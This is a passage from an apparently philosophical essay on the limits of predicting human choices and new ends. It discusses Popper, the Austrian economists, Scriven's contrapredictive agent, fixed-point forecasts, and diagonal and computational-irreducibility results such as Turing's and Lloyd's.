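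This is a good objection to calling the argument a purely logical refutation, but a weaker one to Popper's conclusion. He wrote that *if* knowledge grows, we can't already have the new part. According to the article itself, past discoveries surprised people and future ones probably will too. Popper can therefore keep his conclusion if he rests it partly on experience. It would then depend on the regularity that people have kept discovering things nobody expected, which we would be using to predict more surprises.

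A different objection concerns how much a forecaster has to say about a discovery in order to predict it. Imagine someone in 1900 who wants to forecast powered flight. She might try to predict:

- *That somebody will succeed.* For this she needs to know that many people are trying and that nothing in physics seems to rule it out.
- *When they will succeed.* She needs some idea of how long comparable problems have taken and how fast engines are improving.
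- *What kind of solution they will find.* By 1900, as Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economics for a creative world*, point out, internal combustion engines were light and powerful enough for many would-be inventors to think that they could somehow fix one to a pair of wings.
- *The content of the solution.* To describe the machine that the Wright brothers flew in 1903, including how the pilot would control it, she would have had to design it herself.

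A forecaster needs to have the discovery already only if she is predicting its content. The Mises Wire article mentions that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build one. They correctly predicted the kind of device, but not the content of the discovery. Popper's premise does not show that such forecasts must fail, and how accurate they are in practice has to be measured.

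The line between the kind of solution and its content isn't sharp, though. "An engine fixed to wings" leaves out most of what the Wrights had to work out, but "a round thing that turns on a rod" describes most of the wheel. With simple inventions, almost any description specific enough to be interesting is already the invention. The same may often be true of new ends. To predict that someone will want to protect a river for its own sake, we have to think of protecting a river for its own sake, which is nearly all there is to the end.

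MacIntyre's story also conflates having an idea with knowing that it is correct. Fermat stated his last theorem in the seventeenth century, so a mathematician in 1980 could have stated it exactly, given good reasons to expect it to be true, and predicted that someone would eventually prove it, all without having the proof. When the possible answers to a question are known, a forecaster can assign a probability to each without having made the discovery. She couldn't have done this for the wheel, because before anyone had the idea, no list of possible answers would have included it.

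Suppose someone thinks of the wheel first and tells nobody. He seals away a drawing of it with a note predicting that people in the next valley will be using wheels within ten years. If they invent it independently in that time, the note will have been right about both the content and the date. But he could not have predicted the content before anyone, himself included, had the idea. This is all that MacIntyre's argument establishes, though it seems to establish more. It leaves open whether a forecaster could reach the idea before the inventor and then correctly predict that the inventor would reach it too.

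That matters for the copy of the physician, which would have her idea before she did. We could still say that nobody predicted a strictly new end, but only because an end no longer counts as strictly new once someone has predicted it. The physician would found the same institution whether or not her end counted as strictly new.

McDonough thinks that Popper's argument works against Marx, who claimed to have a scientific theory, but fails against Oswald Spengler, who relied on a kind of intuition in writing about the decline of the West. Popper's second step covers only prediction by rational or scientific methods. I doubt that this restriction helps defenders of intuition or mental simulation much when the prediction is about the content of an invention, because someone who intuits what the wheel will be like has already thought of the wheel, as has someone who deduces it.

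### From inventions to choices

Economists of the Austrian school, which explains markets by individuals' purposes and valuations, extended the point from knowledge to wants. As O'Neill reconstructs their reasoning, people come to want new things when someone invents them, and inventions depend on knowledge, so if nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, nobody can predict everything people will want. This is close to the claim that new ends are unpredictable, and the same limits apply to it. Someone in 1800 could reasonably have predicted that people would want to hear news sooner, but not that they would want a radio.

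The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Human Action* (1949) that people in business can't calculate what customers will want, so they rely on the same understanding of other people that historians use, but apply it to the future. A shoemaker deciding what to make for next winter has to anticipate how other people will value boots, and there is no formula for weighing what he knows about them. Mises called this kind of foresight *anticipative understanding* and thought that profits go to those who are better at it. He also denied that anyone can put a meaningful number on the chance of a single event of this kind because, unlike a lottery ticket, it doesn't belong to a class of similar cases.

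Mises's view is therefore a version of the position that such action can be predicted only by simulating the agent's reasoning. He gives a reason to expect skill in forecasting, since someone who regularly makes profits may well understand customers better than her rivals do. But if a long record of profits can reveal this skill, so could a long record of numerical forecasts, because anyone could check how often events given a 70 percent chance took place. Refusing to use numbers makes the same skill harder to measure.

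G. L. S. Shackle was more radical. In a 1958 passage that O'Neill quotes, he repeated Neurath's point about inventions and added that anyone who calls a decision predictable either contradicts themselves or gives up the concept of a decision.

Shackle's claim is partly right from the point of view of the person deciding, because if the physician already knew for certain that she would leave her practice, she would have nothing left to decide. But it doesn't follow that her friend can't know. If someone has ordered coffee after lunch every day for ten years, her colleagues can predict that she will order it today, and she still chooses to. Shackle could reply that she is acting from habit and not really deciding. But that would limit "decision" to acts that nobody can predict and make his claim true by definition, which is the fault that Mises Wire finds in Popper.

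### Dodging a car and inventing shoes

James Buchanan, who thought Shackle's claim held only for creative choices, gave two examples in a chapter of Kirzner's collection *Method, Process, and Austrian Economics* (1982). In one, a man walking along a road sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. In the other, a barefoot man with sore feet sees some cowhide, imagines shoes, and makes a pair. Both men act for a purpose, but Buchanan thought a scientist might have predicted the jump, since a rat would have done much the same, and not the shoes. He criticised Mises for putting both under one theory of purposeful action, which he thought didn't really explain what people do because it would fit anything they might do.

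Buchanan found the same division in Adam Smith. Smith supposed that if it takes two days to kill a beaver and one day to kill a deer, one beaver will exchange for two deer. An economist can derive that ratio from the hunting times, but not that somebody would first imagine specialising in beavers and trading for deer when everyone had always hunted for themselves.

A forecaster can do a good deal with this, and Buchanan thought she could do even better by predicting the behavior of a group's average member rather than of individuals. But he did not think she could extend her methods to creative choice by adding probabilities, because someone making a creative choice produces the alternatives in the act of choosing. To keep the two kinds of choice apart in practice, he proposed a rule that an economist whose prediction fails must admit that it was false, and may not excuse it by saying that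 people must have chosen creatively. Without such a rule, nobody could ever show that a choice she had classed as reactive was unpredictable.

Karen Vaughn replied in Kirzner's volume that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of choice. Suppose a state taxes spirits. People buy less, and some switch to beer. Later, some drive across the state line to buy cheaper bottles, and others start illegal stills. Eventually somebody invents a legal, untaxed substitute. All of these people are reacting to a price, and in some sense an economist could have predicted everything they did. Yet inventing the substitute is plainly creative, and even realizing that beer will do takes a little imagination.

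Vaughn also looked more closely at the rat experiments Buchanan had in mind, in which John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues made rats press levers for food and water and set "prices" by changing how many presses each reward required. The rats consumed more of a reward when its price fell, as economic theory predicts. But after each change they usually tried things out for three or four days before settling into a new pattern, and different rats settled on different amounts. The experimenters could predict how much a rat would consume only once it had settled. Before then, they could predict only whether its consumption would rise or fall. So even rats are not simply reactive, and for Vaughn the important question is whether the agent is learning something new.

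Her distinction is more useful to a forecaster than Buchanan's, because we can often tell whether people are working within settled habits and institutions or still working out what to do, whereas we often can't tell whether a choice was creative. In Vaughn's example, an economist can say quite a lot about a barefoot man on his way to market to buy shoes, including what he will give up to pay for them, but very little about why someone invents shoes when he does, or how he will sell them to people who have never seen any. The liquor tax lies in between. The economist knows that people are looking for a cheap legal drink but not what they will find, so she can predict only the kind of solution.

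Buchanan and Vanberg later added that even people who mostly react to what others have created may act creatively if they want to. So a forecaster can't divide people into the creative and the reactive beforehand. Even a sound prediction about a group of shopkeepers may fail for the one who thinks of something new.

They also argued that we can't know what our problems will be tomorrow, partly because today's solutions will create some of them. This argument bears more directly on new ends than the usual examples of inventions do. The inventor of a substitute drink was trying to solve a problem that an economist could have described when the tax came in. By contrast, nobody wanted to stop websites from tracking their visitors until other people had worked out how to build websites.

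In *The Market as a Creative Process* (1991), Buchanan and Vanberg compared this open-ended development to the thermodynamics of systems far from equilibrium, which Ilya Prigogine studied. In the later article, they argued that anyone who understood creative choice could have predicted that socialist planning would fail, because planners have to specify a result in advance and so leave little room for creativity. Their argument derives a prediction about whole economies from the claim that individual creative choices are unpredictable.

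### Is there anything to know yet?

Shackle thought that the future does not yet exist, rather than merely being unknown. Ludwig Lachmann, another Austrian School economist, concluded that economists "must confine their generalizations to the knowable past". O'Neill calls the position behind this conclusion *radical subjectivism*, and argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

In O'Neill's example, an entrepreneur is considering whether to launch a new product, which she thinks will be worth launching if more than a certain number of people will buy it at a certain price. Suppose she needs more than 10,000 buyers at £20. On the older Austrian view, the statement "more than 10,000 people will buy it at £20 next year" is already true or already false, but she can't know which. On the radical view it is not yet either, because she, her competitors and her customers still have to make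 the choices that will settle it. Someone who holds the radical view can still accept that either more than 10,000 people will buy it or they won't. Similarly, if a coin toss is really undetermined, the coin will either land heads or not, but while it is in the air, neither "it will land heads" nor "it will not land heads" is true yet.

Aristotle discussed the idea that some statements about the future are not yet true or false, using the example of a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow, and medieval philosophers argued about it at length. O'Neill points out that anyone who accepts this idea has to give up the standard logic on which every statement is true or false, and also has to reconcile the idea with special relativity, in which two observers moving very fast relative to each other can disagree about whether a distant event is in the future. If the event were a product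 launch, a statement about its success would already be true or false for one observer but not yet for the other. O'Neill doesn't try to settle this question, because he thinks very little in economics depends on it.

Suppose the entrepreneur forecasts that more than 10,000 people will buy the product, and they do. Someone who holds the older view will say that her forecast was true, while the radical will say that it *became* true. If we can know only what is already true, nobody can know that the product will sell, but we could redefine knowledge to include statements that will come true. These are differences in wording, and the entrepreneur could have had excellent grounds for her forecast in either case. If seven out of ten similar products sold more than 10,000, and most of the people she surveyed said they wanted this one, she had better grounds than a rival who guessed.

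Lachmann's conclusion follows only if a forecast must already be true to be reasonable. O'Neill seems clearly right that a forecast can be reasonable without already being true. We can reasonably rely on a weather forecast without first deciding whether statements about tomorrow's rain are true today.

Israel Kirzner had dealt with a similar puzzle, raised by Buchanan and Vanberg, about how an entrepreneur can be mistaken about a future that people have still to create. According to O'Neill, Kirzner granted them that the future is indeterminate and that nobody can call the entrepreneur mistaken beforehand. But we can call her mistaken afterwards if, for example, she makes 10,000 units and sells 400. A forecaster doesn't need more than this, since forecasts can be scored only after the event.

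As O'Neill says, his argument does not affect Popper's. The entrepreneur in his example already knows what the product is, so she can describe it to customers and compare it with others. If nobody had thought of the product yet, she could not write down the statement whose truth O'Neill and the radicals disagree about. She could still make forecasts about it using a vaguer description, such as "whatever this company launches in five years' time will sell more than 10,000 units in its first year". We can make the same sort of forecast about whether the physician's institution will survive, whatever it turns out to be.

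Hayek's idea of pattern prediction covers forecasts like these. He considered them real predictions because they rule something out. We can't use the theory of evolution to predict which species will appear next, but it would be strong evidence against the theory if horses began giving birth to foals with wings. Buchanan and Vanberg relied on the same idea when they argued that we can understand how different rules tend to work, and choose between them, without knowing what people will do under them.

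Pattern predictions can be weak, though. "The physician will found something that helps people" rules out so little that it would hardly count as a success if it came true. "She will found something outside the hospital system that serves patients with several illnesses" is riskier and much more useful, but it still doesn't name the institution. Unless the two sides agree on the description beforehand, both can easily say the forecast supports their view, one because it came true and the other because it left out what was new.

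### Possibilities that nobody can list

Koppl and colleagues give a different argument for unpredictability, one that doesn't depend on free choice or on whether the future exists. To build a model, a physicist or economist first lists the variables that matter, such as the positions and speeds of the planets or the prices and quantities of goods. The full range of values these can take is the system's *phase space*. She then writes equations that describe how the system moves through that space. They argue that in an economy the list of variables keeps changing in ways nobody can state beforehand, so nobody can write the equations.

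They distinguish this from the unpredictability of chaotic systems. In one standard chaotic equation, a difference in the sixteenth decimal place makes the results completely different after about fifty steps. The forecaster in that case has the right equation and lacks only exact enough data. Someone forecasting the economy of 2010 from the economy of 1940 would have lacked the variables. Alan Turing's theoretical work on computing machines eventually led to web browsers and tablet computers, and a model built in his time could not have included their prices.

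Koppl and colleagues' best example is a Japanese company called BookScan. Its founder, Yusuke Ohki, had 2,000 books cluttering his Tokyo apartment, so he scanned them into his iPad. He realised that other people might pay for this, started a company, and soon had competitors. The makers of the iPad probably did not have this use in mind, but they had created the opportunity for it. Koppl and colleagues say that the iPad *enabled* BookScan without causing it. Each new product makes others possible. Unlike Shackle's account, theirs allows new possibilities to arise even if no individual is especially creative.

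Koppl and colleagues reject the idea that all possible goods were there from the start, in some enormous space, and that economists just hadn't listed them yet. Their example is a screwdriver, which can be used as an aerial for a short-wave radio. We can list that use now, but to list it in 1850 someone would have had to anticipate radio. They conclude that no algorithm can list every use of a screwdriver.

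Taken literally, that is too strong, because a simple program could print every possible string of letters up to some length, including "use it as an aerial for a short-wave radio". But nobody in 1850 could have understood that string or picked it out from the nonsense around it. The forecaster lacks a list of possibilities that she can recognise as possibilities. This weaker claim still explains why she can't write a useful equation or list the ends that the physician might adopt.

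Pavel Pelikan, one of four economists who commented on the article, suggested that causes might work by chance and still be causes. Koppl and colleagues replied that using probabilities instead would also require her to know the set of possible outcomes. We can give each face of a die a probability of one sixth because we know that there are six faces. We cannot divide probability among outcomes that nobody can state. But they made an exception for events described "only in very general terms".

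A forecaster can always put a probability on "other", as she could with the physicians' records, and a long run of similar forecasts would show whether her figure was about right. But she can't divide that probability any further. The argument from unlistable possibilities is therefore strong against claims to forecast the content of an innovation, but weak against forecasts of how often innovations occur or whether they last. Koppl and colleagues themselves forecast a general tendency for the number of different goods to grow. They cite estimates of about 300 different goods for the Yanomami people of the Amazon and about 10 billion for New York City.

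Koppl and colleagues report that the other commentators raised different concerns. Ulrich Witt objected that Koppl and colleagues were denying the principle that everything has a cause. They answered that they had rejected only a narrow sense of "cause", in which laws and earlier conditions fix the effect, though they admitted to doubting the broader principle as well. John Foster thought they dismissed mathematics too quickly, and they replied that they had spoken well of several mathematical tools, including the network theory he favoured. David Colander wanted economists to think like engineers and look for whatever strategy would bring about the best change. They answered that nobody can rank strategies from worst to best without a settled set of possibilities to compare.

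Koppl and colleagues do not fully answer Witt's worry. They claim that the economy is not even deterministic because nobody can write the equations that would determine it, but this confuses what we can write down with what determines the outcome. The iPad, the books and Ohki are physical things, and a complete physical description of Tokyo would not need a separate entry for "book-scanning companies". If physical laws determine what happens, they determined that BookScan would appear, even though no economist could have had a variable for it beforehand. The argument shows at most that there are no exact laws stated in terms of goods and prices. Davidson reached a similar conclusion about laws stated in terms of beliefs and desires.

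For the same reason, the argument does not rule out running a copy of the physician. Whoever runs it doesn't have to list the institutions she might found, because the copy would come up with one the same way she does. A copy of her alone might not be enough, since she may get the idea from a patient she meets next month or a device someone else has yet to invent. The copy would then have to include those people too, and perhaps the person running it.

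## Proofs about the limits of predicting a decision

If a forecaster runs a copy of the physician and plans to tell her the result, the copy has to include that conversation, because the physician may take the forecast into account when she decides. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proved several results about forecasts that affect what they forecast. Others have asked whether a forecaster can predict someone's decision by a shorter route than the person takes to reach it. If not, the forecaster may have to run a copy.

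### An agent who works out the forecast

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, started from forecasts that fail because people hear them. One of his examples was the pollster George Gallup's forecast that Thomas Dewey would win the American presidential election that Harry Truman won. A forecast can also fail this way when the forecaster doesn't announce it. When an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record, the driver can tell that the insurer expects another accident, and he may drive more carefully and avoid one.

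Scriven called a person *contrapredictive* if surprising the forecaster matters more to her than anything else that depends on the choice. Suppose that leaving her practice is worth 10 to the physician, staying is worth 7, and surprising her friend is worth another 5. She will stay if she thinks her friend expects her to leave (12 against 10), and leave if she thinks her friend expects her to stay (15 against 7). Tossing a coin would give her friend an even chance of being right, but if she can work out the prediction, she can be certain of surprising her friend.

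Scriven argued that nobody can rationally predict the physician's choice if three conditions hold:

- She has at least two options and chooses between them rationally.
- She is contrapredictive.
- She knows all the information the forecaster is using, and can calculate what follows from it before she has to choose.

Suppose the forecaster's information implied that the physician would leave. She would work this out too, and stay. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast.

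Scriven counted skill as information, along with records. An experienced clinician may give reliable prognoses without knowing how he reaches them, and his skill counts once a trial period has shown that he is reliable. The same applies to the friend who imagines herself in the physician's place. If the physician can tell what her friend will imagine, she can defy that forecast as easily as one based on a thousand physicians' records. So the argument gives mental simulation no advantage over laws.

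Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument relies on a hidden assumption that the forecaster and the physician both have enough time to finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work through the physician's calculations to predict her, including the physician's attempt to work out the forecast, and the physician has to work through the forecaster's calculations to defy the forecast. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other has available. A forecaster with 1,001 steps can then predict a physician with 1,000, and a physician with 1,002 steps can defy that forecaster, but no pair of numbers lets both finish. If the forecaster runs out of time, we learn only that the forecaster was too slow, and if the physician runs out of time, the physician can't defy the forecast.

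Giving the physician unlimited time doesn't fix the argument, because the forecaster could have unlimited time too, and then neither might ever stop calculating. Lewis and Richardson accepted only that for any possible forecaster there is some possible person she can't predict. This is much weaker than what Scriven wanted to show, which is that there could be a person whom no possible forecaster could predict. The weaker claim would still be true if every actual person were predictable by someone with more computing power.

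### A box with two lamps

Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a simpler version of the puzzle in which speed doesn't matter. A box has a green lamp and a red lamp. Entering the forecast "green" lights the red lamp, and entering "red" lights the green one. The forecaster can take as long as she likes, but she has to enter her forecast before the box acts. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*. The intelligence that Laplace imagined should be able to predict everything in a deterministic world, but any forecast it entered into this *counterpredictive device* would be wrong, even though the device is deterministic and simple enough for a student to build.

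A forecaster can fail even when she knows exactly what the box will do. A technician who knows the wiring can type "green", write "red" on a slip of paper, and put the slip in her pocket. The slip will be right, but any prediction she types into the box will be wrong.

Chris Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, credits Rummens and Cuypers with emphasising that the paradox arises only if the forecast is a physical event inside the universe. An intelligence outside the universe, which watched without affecting anything, could predict the box. If F is the forecast that goes into the box and A is the lamp that lights, a correct forecast requires A = F, but the wiring guarantees that A ≠ F. The outside intelligence makes a separate forecast, G, which is correct if A = G, and the wiring doesn't prevent that. The slip in the technician's pocket works like G even though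 it is inside the universe, because it has no effect on the box. Similarly, an astronomer can announce where Mars will be because the announcement doesn't affect Mars.

Scriven's conclusion was therefore too strong. In a deterministic world, a complete description of the facts, including the forecast itself, implies what his contrapredictive agent will do. But the forecaster can't derive that action by a method that the agent can also follow in time to do something else.

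Ismael and Dorst disagree about why nobody inside the universe could know as much as Laplace's intelligence. Ismael argues that even a full list of past events doesn't determine the next one unless we add that nothing is missing from the list. Something missing from it might interfere, like the starlight that was still on its way to Mary. Dorst prefers Ismael's earlier explanation that the laws of nature only summarise everything that ever happens, including the future. On this view, nobody can know the laws yet if such a box lies ahead. This matters for Laplace's claim but makes little difference to someone forecasting one box or one person. As Dorst points out, it would be easy to build the box so that small measurement errors didn't affect which lamp lit.

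### When a public forecast can be right

Most people who hear a forecast about themselves are less likely than the lamp box to do the opposite. Let r(p) be what happens if a forecaster announces p. Her forecast is right only if r(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point* of r. For the lamp box, r has no fixed point, since r("green") is red and r("red") is green.

Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share p of the vote. Some supporters stay at home when their candidate seems to be winning, so the actual share is 0.7 − 0.4p. If the pollster announces 70 percent, the candidate gets 42 percent. If she announces 42 percent, the candidate gets 53.2 percent. But she can find an accurate forecast by solving p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5. If she announces 50 percent, the candidate gets 50 percent, even though the announcement changed some people's behaviour.

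In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions. The main condition is that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announced figure never makes the result jump. This is enough in the pollster's case because an announcement of 0 percent can't be too high and one of 100 percent can't be too low, so the announced share must match the result at some point as it rises from 0 to 100.

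To find the fixed point, the pollster has to know how voters would react to announcements she hasn't made, which is difficult. There may also be more than one fixed point. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they believe that it will survive, it does, so either forecast would come true. A forecaster who announces one of them is partly choosing the outcome, and her success is therefore poor evidence that she understood the bank.

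A single contrary person is harder to forecast than an electorate because her choice jumps from one option to another. Individual voters jump too, but if different announcements would change different voters' minds, the total moves fairly smoothly. (It would not if a million people all switched sides as soon as a poll passed 50 percent.)

Scriven thought that a contrapredictive person could defy forecasts of frequencies as well. If the forecaster says he will choose from the first half of his options r percent of the time, he can do so 100 − r percent of the time. But this rule has a fixed point at 50 percent, where he will choose from the first half exactly as often as forecast. To defy every forecast, he needs a discontinuous rule, such as always choosing from the first half when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and never when it is more.

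The same holds for forecasts of a single event. A lamp box might take as input a forecast of the probability that its green lamp will light. If the green lamp lights whenever the input is below 50 percent, and the red lamp lights otherwise, no forecast is right. If a random device instead lights the green lamp with probability 1 − p when the input is p, the forecast "50 percent" is right, but it is no more informative than a coin toss. So a fixed point guarantees that a public forecast could be correct, but not that it would be useful.

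### Programs that do the opposite

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program as input and uses H to check whether that program would stop if run on its own text. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if H outputs "no", so H must either be wrong about this case or give no output.

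Dorst notes that this has the same structure as the lamp box, and Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the resemblance helps to solve the paradox. In both cases the reaction to the forecast has no fixed point. But the contrary program calculates H's answer itself, as Scriven's agent does, so nobody has to tell it. If H works by running whatever program it examines, it will run the contrary program, which runs H, which runs the contrary program again, and H will never answer. A forecaster that fails to finish is one of the outcomes Lewis and Richardson described.

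Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, apply the construction to an agent who falsifies any prediction about herself. They conclude that if people have free will, it involves something uncomputable that no ordinary computer could simulate. That doesn't follow from the proof. If the forecasting method is a program, the contrary agent is also a program, and a rather simple one. The contradiction shows that no program predicts every agent correctly, not that there is an agent no program can predict. For any single yes-or-no decision, either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gets it right, though it is hard to know which one to use.

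### Processes without shortcuts

We can sometimes work out the result of a process without carrying out every step. For example, you can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 with 99 additions, or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result to get 5,050. Physics has many such shortcuts. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, give the example of a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can predict well from Kepler's laws without tracking its molecules.

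Stephen Wolfram called a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so finding the result requires carrying out essentially every step. His examples were cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. For some of these rules, nobody has found a way to get the thousandth row without working through the 999 before it. Wolfram strongly suspected that human brains are irreducible too, and that this is why our wills seem free.

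That was an unproved suspicion, and Krumm and Müller point out that Wolfram never defined irreducibility exactly. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that a function f is irreducible if every efficient way of computing f(n) also has to compute essentially all of the values from f(1) to f(n − 1). Krumm and Müller think it is unclear how many functions meet this definition and whether it suits questions about free will.

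Irreducibility also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. There might be no shortcut for predicting the weather on a gas planet, even though there is one for predicting its orbit. Similarly, the physician's exact train of thought could be irreducible even though her age and working hours are a good guide to whether she will leave.

### Lloyd's theorem

Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proved something more definite about shortcuts. Imagine a list of all possible *deciders*, meaning programs that take a question and answer yes or no. Each gets a limited number of steps, T, which may be larger for longer questions and longer programs. Silence after T steps counts as "no". A table of their answers might begin like this:

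| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

Suppose a general method can work out any entry in the full table within T steps. It can then be used to build a contrary decider, which answers each question with the opposite of the diagonal entry (in bold). Its answers to these three questions are no, yes and no. Reversing an answer takes almost no extra time, so the contrary decider also finishes within T steps and must be somewhere in the list. But it differs from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on down the list. If it were decider 57, it would differ from itself on question 57. So there is no such method, and any general way of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves.

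This explains why no universal shortcut exists for predicting other people's decisions or our own. Lloyd also writes that a forecaster must compute at least as much as the decider *on average*, but the diagonal argument shows only that this is sometimes true. A method could still be quick in nearly all the cases anyone cares about.

A forecaster that needs more steps than the decider could still finish first if it ran on a faster machine. Lloyd cites a result of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns which implies that the contrary decider needs at most roughly T² steps, so a question that takes a decider 1,000 steps might take the contrary decider about a million. A machine 10,000 times as fast as the decider would run a million steps in a tenth of the time the decider takes to run 1,000.

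Lloyd himself gives a good example of a shortcut. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that he might choose anything, and then order half a plate of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife always knew what he would order because she knew what he usually had. She had no general method for predicting all deciders, and she probably did not simulate his deliberation.

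The theorem also has few implications for forecasters who are allowed to make mistakes. Lloyd reports that any method for predicting all deciders must fail some fraction of the time, but that better and better methods can lower the failure rate. Some failures are acceptable to someone who only wants to be right about most physicians.

### Does an accurate forecast have to contain a copy?

To find out whether a person is the source of his own decisions, Krumm and Müller think we should ask what predicting those decisions requires, not how fast it can be done. They imagine John Smith, a talented cook who can make thousands of breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan his apartment during the night, simulate everything in it on a computer locked in a safe, and correctly compute what he makes for breakfast.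 The computer may finish before dawn or not until the afternoon. In either case, Krumm and Müller ask whether it had to go through something that corresponds to John's thoughts about his wife.

If nearly every successful method has to do this, John's decision has what they call *computational sourcehood*. An accurate forecast would then have to contain a structure-preserving copy of the process, no matter how slowly the forecaster worked. This result would be stronger than Lloyd's, which concerns only the number of steps.

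Krumm and Müller have not proved their conjecture, which concerns *universal machines*. These can reproduce the output of any other machine from a description of it, as a laptop can run any program. The universal machines in textbooks work step by step, and we can read the original machine's state from the universal machine's state. Krumm and Müller wanted to show that universal machines must generally work this way, but they ran into several difficulties.

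First, the claim has exceptions. A machine might compute an enormous prime number and then stop without printing anything. A universal machine could contain a special instruction to recognise that machine's description and stop at once, without computing the prime. The narrowed claim therefore covers a sufficiently varied set of machines rather than all of them.

It is also hard to define what counts as containing a copy. If we may use any method to find the copy, then a clock would count as containing a copy of everything, because we could read the time and do the whole simulation ourselves. Allowing only simple methods would miss some real copies, because a universal machine could go through every step of the simulation but encrypt most of its work. Krumm and Müller therefore suggested that similar states of the original should correspond to similar states of the copy. They could not define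 "similar" precisely enough for a proof, so the conjecture remains open.

The conjecture is about machines that reproduce the behaviour of every other machine for every input. Even if someone proved it, predicting one breakfast might not require copying John's reasoning. A neighbour who has noticed that John makes the omelette on his wedding anniversary can predict the omelette from the calendar.

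### Newer proofs and their premises

Azadi's 2025 preprint, *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that for any truly autonomous system, there are questions about its behaviour that no algorithm can decide. A system is autonomous in this sense if it has internal states of its own, generates actions from them, and exchanges information with its surroundings. Azadi reasons that to achieve arbitrary goals, such a system must be able to carry out any computation, so Turing's result applies to it.

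The proof shows how to design an autonomous system that can carry out any computation, but not that every autonomous system can, so it doesn't support so general a claim. Azadi's definition of irreducibility also has a problem. It requires the shortest program that produces a result to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes, but a short program can run for a very long time. The shortest program can't be much longer than the program for the process itself, so only processes that finish within some fixed number of steps could meet the definition.

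Jérôme Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, is more explicit about what the proof assumes. The main premises are roughly these:

- The act is what first singles out one of the possible continuations. Before the act, nobody and nothing connected with the situation has the exact answer.
- Adding a device that only reads information, and affects nothing, doesn't change what kind of act it is.
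- Anyone could install any efficient procedure as a device of this sort.

An efficient procedure here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Suppose such a procedure could predict the act exactly. If someone installed a device that ran it, the device would produce the prediction before the act, so the act would no longer be what first singled out the continuation. But the device affects nothing, so by the second premise it can't have changed what kind of act this is. The premises therefore rule out any efficient procedure that predicts such acts exactly.

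Clech then adds the premise that completed acts leave short records which a computer can check efficiently. Together, the premises imply that P ≠ NP, which means that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently but not find efficiently. Whether this is true is one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. Clech says that the paper does not prove that human decisions satisfy the premises. Proving that they do would also settle P versus NP, so it would probably be very hard.

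If someone built an efficient device that predicted a class of decisions perfectly, a defender of the theorem would have to deny that those decisions were acts of the required kind or give up another premise. So the theorem gives a more precise form to the view that free acts are unpredictable, but little independent reason to believe it.

### Proofs about choice and new ends

None of these proofs depends on anyone having a new purpose. The lamp box has no purposes, and a physician who stays in her practice just to surprise her friend has a familiar one. A physician who adopts an end that nobody has had before may not care what anyone predicts about her, and then Scriven's argument doesn't apply to her. The proofs therefore can't explain why a new end should be harder to predict than a familiar one. Azadi hopes to explain how new purposes arise, but Azadi's model starts with the agent's goal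 already fixed, and Clech's starts with a set of possible continuations from which the act selects one.

The arguments about fixed points need a set of possible outcomes too. The pollster can solve her equation because every possible result is a number between 0 and 1. If the friend wants to announce what the physician will found, she has no such range to search. And if she did think of the institution and told the physician about it, the physician might like the idea and found it. The forecast would be a fixed point, and it would be right, but only because the friend had supplied the end. (Popper's argument that we can't already have tomorrow's knowledge concerns the earlier step of thinking of the institution at all.)

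These limits matter much less for a forecast that the physician has a 20 percent chance of leaving. She may never hear it, and if she does, it will probably affect her only slightly. A forecaster who knows roughly how much can allow for that. Turing's and Lloyd's theorems don't rule out such a forecast, because they concern methods that must be right about every decider.

Suppose Krumm and Müller are right that any machine able to reproduce all of John's behaviour has to go through his thoughts about his wife. The scientists still don't have to go through those thoughts themselves. They could open the safe, read "omelette with cranberries and maple syrup", and have no idea why he wanted it. So even a proof that accurate forecasts require a copy of the agent would not show that the forecaster has to understand the agent from the inside.

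## Experiments on how people predict one another

People can usually tell whether a driver will let them merge, or whether someone wants a conversation to end, without scanning anyone's apartment or running a copy of anyone. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people do this. The disagreement matters here because the view that a new end can be understood only by simulation assumes that people can simulate one another with some accuracy.

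### Deciding without acting

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, describe two ways an engineer can predict how a new plane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. Only imagining the wind tunnel test won't help her unless she already knows a lot about how planes behave, because she has no real model to watch. Someone predicting a person is better placed because she has a real human mind available, her own.

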